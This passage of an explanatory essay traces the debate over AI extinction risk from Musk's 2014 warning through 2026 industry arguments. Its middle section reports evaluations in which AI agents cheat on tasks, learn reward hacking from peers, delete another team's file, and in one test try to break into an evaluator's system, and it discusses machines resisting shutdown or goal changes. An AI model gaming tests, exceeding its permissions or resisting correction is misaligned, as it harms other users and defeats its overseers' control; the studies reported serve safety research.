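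LeCun acknowledged a remaining risk, that people might accidentally build a system with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. He thought this risk was low because engineers can change a machine's goals directly, which they can't do with a person. Russell has the better argument here, at least for very capable systems. A robot whose only goal is to get coffee would fail at that goal if it were given a new one, just as it would if it were switched off, so it has the same reason to resist both. It might not be able to resist, though, and people can fix the mistake if they notice it while the machine is still weak.

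Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested in the thread that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to human survival. If so, they disagreed more about how much risk is acceptable than about machines.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2019, LeCun also argued that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". That argument no longer holds, because AI agents now plan and carry out tasks with little supervision in fields from finance to engineering. These agents also make Etzioni's calculator comparison outdated, since a calculator never looks for an unexpected way to get its answer.

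The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported rates as high as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This is like the budget example, except that the resource was disk space instead of money and the unscored variable was the other team's work.

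The difference in cheating rates between models supports both men. One model's rate of 0.8% suggests that developers can train most of this behaviour away, as LeCun expected. But a large and competent company released a model that cheated in most runs, so it was not safe to assume that developers wouldn't be "so stupid".

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it tested for it. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system by permitted means. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and concluded that the details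 of training matter a great deal. This is evidence against a simple reading of the budget example, in which better optimizers always do more harm to whatever is left unscored. But AISI is concerned that a more capable model's cheating could be harder to detect and more damaging, even at the same rate.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security tasks under three sets of instructions. Under the strictest, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the instructions increased it for four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure, much as Zador's robot might move from the button to the forcefield. This is only a partial test of LeCun's safeguards, because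 an instruction differs from a term in the objective a model was trained on.

AI agents also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate cheat, 33% cheated. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem.

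This is good evidence for Russell's first two steps. Machines with no known grudge against anyone do pursue what the test measures at the expense of what its designers wanted. The evidence for his third step is much thinner. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a task is not trying to stay switched on, and most of these shortcuts end with the task. The nearest thing to an instrumental goal is a case from AISI, in which staff had accidentally made a task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system, because access would have helped. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and it falls far short of a machine that humans can't stop. Nobody can calculate the probability of a takeover from a cheating rate, whether it is 0.8% or 62.8%.

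### A different story about magic

Russell's argument replaces Musk's metaphor with other old stories rather than defending it. Besides Midas, Russell mentioned the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water as ordered and floods the house. The broom is dangerous because it obeys, unlike Musk's demon, which opposes the magician.

The right precautions depend on whether the danger is a malicious machine, like Musk's demon, or one that follows orders too literally, like the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice." People worried about malice will want stronger containment, while those worried about literal obedience will try to give better orders or, as Russell proposed in 2019, stop building machines that treat their orders as fixed and complete. He wanted machines that are uncertain about what people value and that leave alone whatever they are unsure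 about.

Musk's image still has one advantage, because if the third step is right, a sufficiently capable broom would also stop the apprentice from breaking the spell, and he would find it hard to tell from a demon. He would also have made the mistake Musk described at MIT, feeling sure that he could control what he had called up. But it was Russell who explained why he couldn't, and Musk's own spam filter example, from the Vanity Fair conference earlier that month, illustrated the reason better than the demon did.

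## Was the warning itself irresponsible?

Some critics thought that Musk was mistaken, that he was doing harm by spreading fear of AI, and that he was the wrong person to be warning anyone. Mark Zuckerberg made the charge famous in 2017, but he had started trying to change Musk's mind less than four weeks after the MIT remark.

### From the dinner to the tweet

On 19 November 2014 Zuckerberg had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto. According to Metz, who revealed the dinner in 2018, Zuckerberg thought Musk was behaving like an alarmist. LeCun came too, along with another researcher from Facebook's new AI lab and two Facebook executives, and the Facebook side spent the meal trying to persuade Musk he was wrong. As LeCun remembered it, Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on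 Tesla's self-driving cars.

The quarrel became public in July 2017, when Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, reports that he also told the governors a version of a story from a Werner Herzog documentary. In the story, an investment fund gives its AI a misspecified objective, like the spam filter's, by telling it only to maximize the value of the portfolio. The AI then bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war.

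On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg answered questions in a live Facebook video. He said he didn't understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that "in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk in that answer, but press reports did. On Tuesday Musk replied to a tweet about it: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." When another user asked Musk for a well-written blog post that might win over sceptics, he said a film was coming soon (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). That evening Zuckerberg posted about his optimism and mentioned that a Facebook paper had won an award at a computer vision conference. Neither the award, which was for narrow AI, nor Musk's tweet was an argument about superintelligence.

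### Safer cars and better diagnoses

Zuckerberg reasoned that anyone arguing against AI is "arguing against safer cars that aren't going to have accidents" and against better diagnosis of the sick. Oren Etzioni had similarly complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car crashes. If a warning delays a safer car by a year, people will die in crashes that the car would have prevented.

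Russell quoted both men in 2019 and asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He thought the argument was backwards, because if nobody deals with the risks there will be no benefits. As evidence, he noted that after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, Italy gave up nuclear power and several other countries announced plans to do so. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

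That example also supports Zuckerberg's argument. Italians gave up their nuclear reactors largely because of the explosion in Ukraine, although none of their own had exploded. Public fear can therefore lead a country to abandon a useful technology even when it works there, and someone who spreads fear without an accident might do the same kind of damage. Musk's 2014 warning also differed from those of safety engineers, who usually name a part that could fail and propose a repair.

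A warning delays benefits only if somebody acts on it in a way that affects useful products. A rule about training the most powerful models wouldn't affect a program that reads X-rays, but a general panic about "AI" might. Musk didn't distinguish between the two kinds of AI in his "demon" remark, although he did in his Edge comment. Still, there is little sign that he delayed self-driving cars, and his own company was hiring people to build them.

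Suppose, though, that a warning does delay such cars by a year and that they would have saved 100,000 lives in that time. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 80,000 risk of extinction equals 100,000 deaths on average. If the warning lowers the risk by more than that, it saves more lives on average than the delay loses, even without counting future generations.

Whether the warning was irresponsible depends on how large the risk is. Andrew Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction over a century was about one in 10 million, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Commenting on a researcher's claim about the next ten years, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, told the BBC in 2026 that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though "nobody really knows how to give a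 sensible estimate" (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*).

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk the warning must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (Ng) | 800 | Impossible, since removing all of it saves only 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 (for illustration) | 8 million | 1.25% |
| 1 in 10 (Hinton) | 800 million | 0.0125% |

The delay would do far more harm than good on Ng's figure, even if the warning eliminated the risk. On Hinton's figure, the delay would be justified if the warning removed just one part in 8,000 of the risk. Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends on the risk being tiny, but gives no reason to think it is. The argument does count against warnings that frighten the public without making anything safer.

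### "Very much a fringe argument"

Another complaint was that the people who worried about AI did not build it. In 2015 Popular Science wrote that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander noticed that such articles kept quoting the same few people, usually Ng and LeCun, and published his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He listed ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Each had to be prominent in AI or machine learning and to have made several strong statements about extreme risk or about machines soon overtaking people. The list included Russell, Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would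 start to matter in practice after that.

A list like this can refute the claim that no real expert worries, but it doesn't show how many do. Alexander's criteria also let in people who were not exactly worried, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected intelligent machines to replace humans and welcomed them as our heirs. Alexander thought most sceptics were saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning research would be stupid. He thought the people worried about AI risk agreed with both points, so he didn't see the two groups as hostile camps.

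In 2016, Etzioni tried to settle the question with a survey of AI researchers that asked only when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter thought it would never happen. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded in his article *No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* that few experts saw a threat.

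Stuart Russell, who had himself answered "more than 25 years," and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in his survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. The two surveys did not conflict about dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents also thought it would be more than 25 years before there was an even chance of human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

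They were right about Etzioni's survey, but their own figure of 15% is not a probability of extinction, because "on balance bad" covers many outcomes short of catastrophe. It also rests on replies from only 29 of the 100 researchers. In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still held that claims about risk should rest on data. In March 2018, at the Amazon conference in Palm Springs, he said that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

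Better data came later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. In that survey, conducted in late 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so this is not a fringe view in the field. Most respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

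None of this measures the danger, because people who are good at building AI may be no better than others at forecasting it. Brooks had made the same point about predicting dates. But if expert opinion is poor evidence, Musk's critics can't use it against him either.

### The wrong messenger

Steven Pinker said in a podcast early in 2018 that if Musk were "really serious about the AI threat" he would stop building self-driving cars. Musk replied, as Morris (2018) reports in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*, that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car's, and general AI, with "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". Musk was right about that. Work on cars might contribute a little to general AI, as Morris acknowledges, but Musk was not warning about self-driving Teslas.

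Pinker's charge fits the rest of Musk's career better. In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, and helped found OpenAI, which aimed to build the kind of AI he feared. In January 2017, at the institute's private meeting in Asilomar, California, he said that "we are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending". Asked how people could live alongside superintelligence, he recommended connecting brains directly to machines, and within months he unveiled Neuralink, a company created to do that. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. That July he announced his own AI lab, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.

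By July 2026 he had mostly stopped resisting. He told The Economist that he was still worried, but that his "philosophical conclusion" was now to look on the bright side. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one can be sad about it "or join the club, I suppose". Less than two months later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Musk replied, "Dario is right." *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported his support on the day the essay appeared.

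It is hard to call this consistent, but Musk's inconsistency is not evidence about AI. Suppose the warnings suited his business, so that he was 80% likely to give them whether or not the danger was real. Hearing them should then not change a listener's opinion at all. A bad motive can make someone's word worthless as evidence, but it can't make it evidence for the opposite. Musk's credibility matters a great deal for the Edge forecast, because he appealed to what he had seen at DeepMind, but the argument about misspecified objectives does not depend on anyone's word.

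The same test applies to the critics. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander reviews Pinker's record. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could not reliably add one trophy to two, and in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

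A fairer complaint about Musk is that he added to the danger he described. At Palm Springs, Sam Harris argued that an arms race between AI developers might leave too little time to make superintelligence safe. Each developer can reason that the others will go ahead anyway, so one more lab makes no difference, or that a careful one even helps. If they all reason this way, the race speeds up. Joining the race can therefore be a reasonable choice for one person even though the industry would be better off if everyone held back, which is perhaps why Musk could run a lab and still support a slowdown that bound everyone.

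### The charges return in 2026

The September 2026 argument began when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his call for a slowdown four days later. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it, as Musk had.

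Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had done before. In 2023 he had told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" against newcomers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run most advanced AI, told CBS there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called such predictions "irresponsible", the word Zuckerberg had used in 2017, and said the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) notes that Huang also thought safety concerns were legitimate and wanted companies to put more engineers on safety. Only weeks earlier, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to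 *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

Ng suspected that the big labs wanted new rules to keep competitors out, whereas Huang said the labs were "not asking for more laws" and wanted "to be relieved of the laws we do have". He may have meant antitrust law, which can forbid competitors to agree on a slowdown. A company might want both new rules and relief from existing ones, so one has to look at the actual proposal to see whom it would favour. Neither accusation bears on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

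The way the wave started is also evidence against the publicity theory. Coxon's post attacked Anthropic, and a company that wanted good publicity would be unlikely to begin by having an employee accuse it of risking everybody's life. Constantin reports that the post had 150 million views and that many people copied its format, some as a joke, but that The Next Web found imitation and no coordination. She also points out that Europe's AI Act already lists loss of control among the risks that companies must consider, along with the engineering risks Ng prefers to discuss. Legislators therefore took the risk seriously before September, though a law can't establish that the risk is real. Samrat X and Sharma gave the simplest reply, which is that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool the public and AI may still kill everyone.

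Of the hosts at the 2014 dinner, LeCun has changed his views the least. He has left Meta (formerly Facebook), and in October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

Zuckerberg has moved further towards Musk's concerns. In a July 2025 public letter about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In September 2026 he opposed a coordinated slowdown, but said that companies should put most of their computing power into serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", the process Musk had described at the Vanity Fair conference in 2014. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that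 Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and that Zuckerberg was proud of having done so without first asking anyone else to do the same. Ten days later, in an interview covered by The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he again complained about rhetoric "filled with doom" and said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

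So he and Musk now disagree mainly about who should slow AI development down. The Muse delay shows that a company can pause on its own when a faulty product would hurt its customers. The incentive is much weaker when the danger falls on everyone, because a lab that pauses takes the whole loss while its rivals share the benefit. Customers also couldn't respond to an extinction by leaving the company, as they can when a product lets them down. The incentive has been unreliable even for ordinary harms. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled people about what its platforms could do to children.

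Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded less confident on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpoge, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis using the company's model Claude. Wang said the proof, if it held up, might begin a new era of AI that people were not prepared for. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and urged the industry to leave its "default path", on the same day that Musk promoted SpaceX's AI on X.
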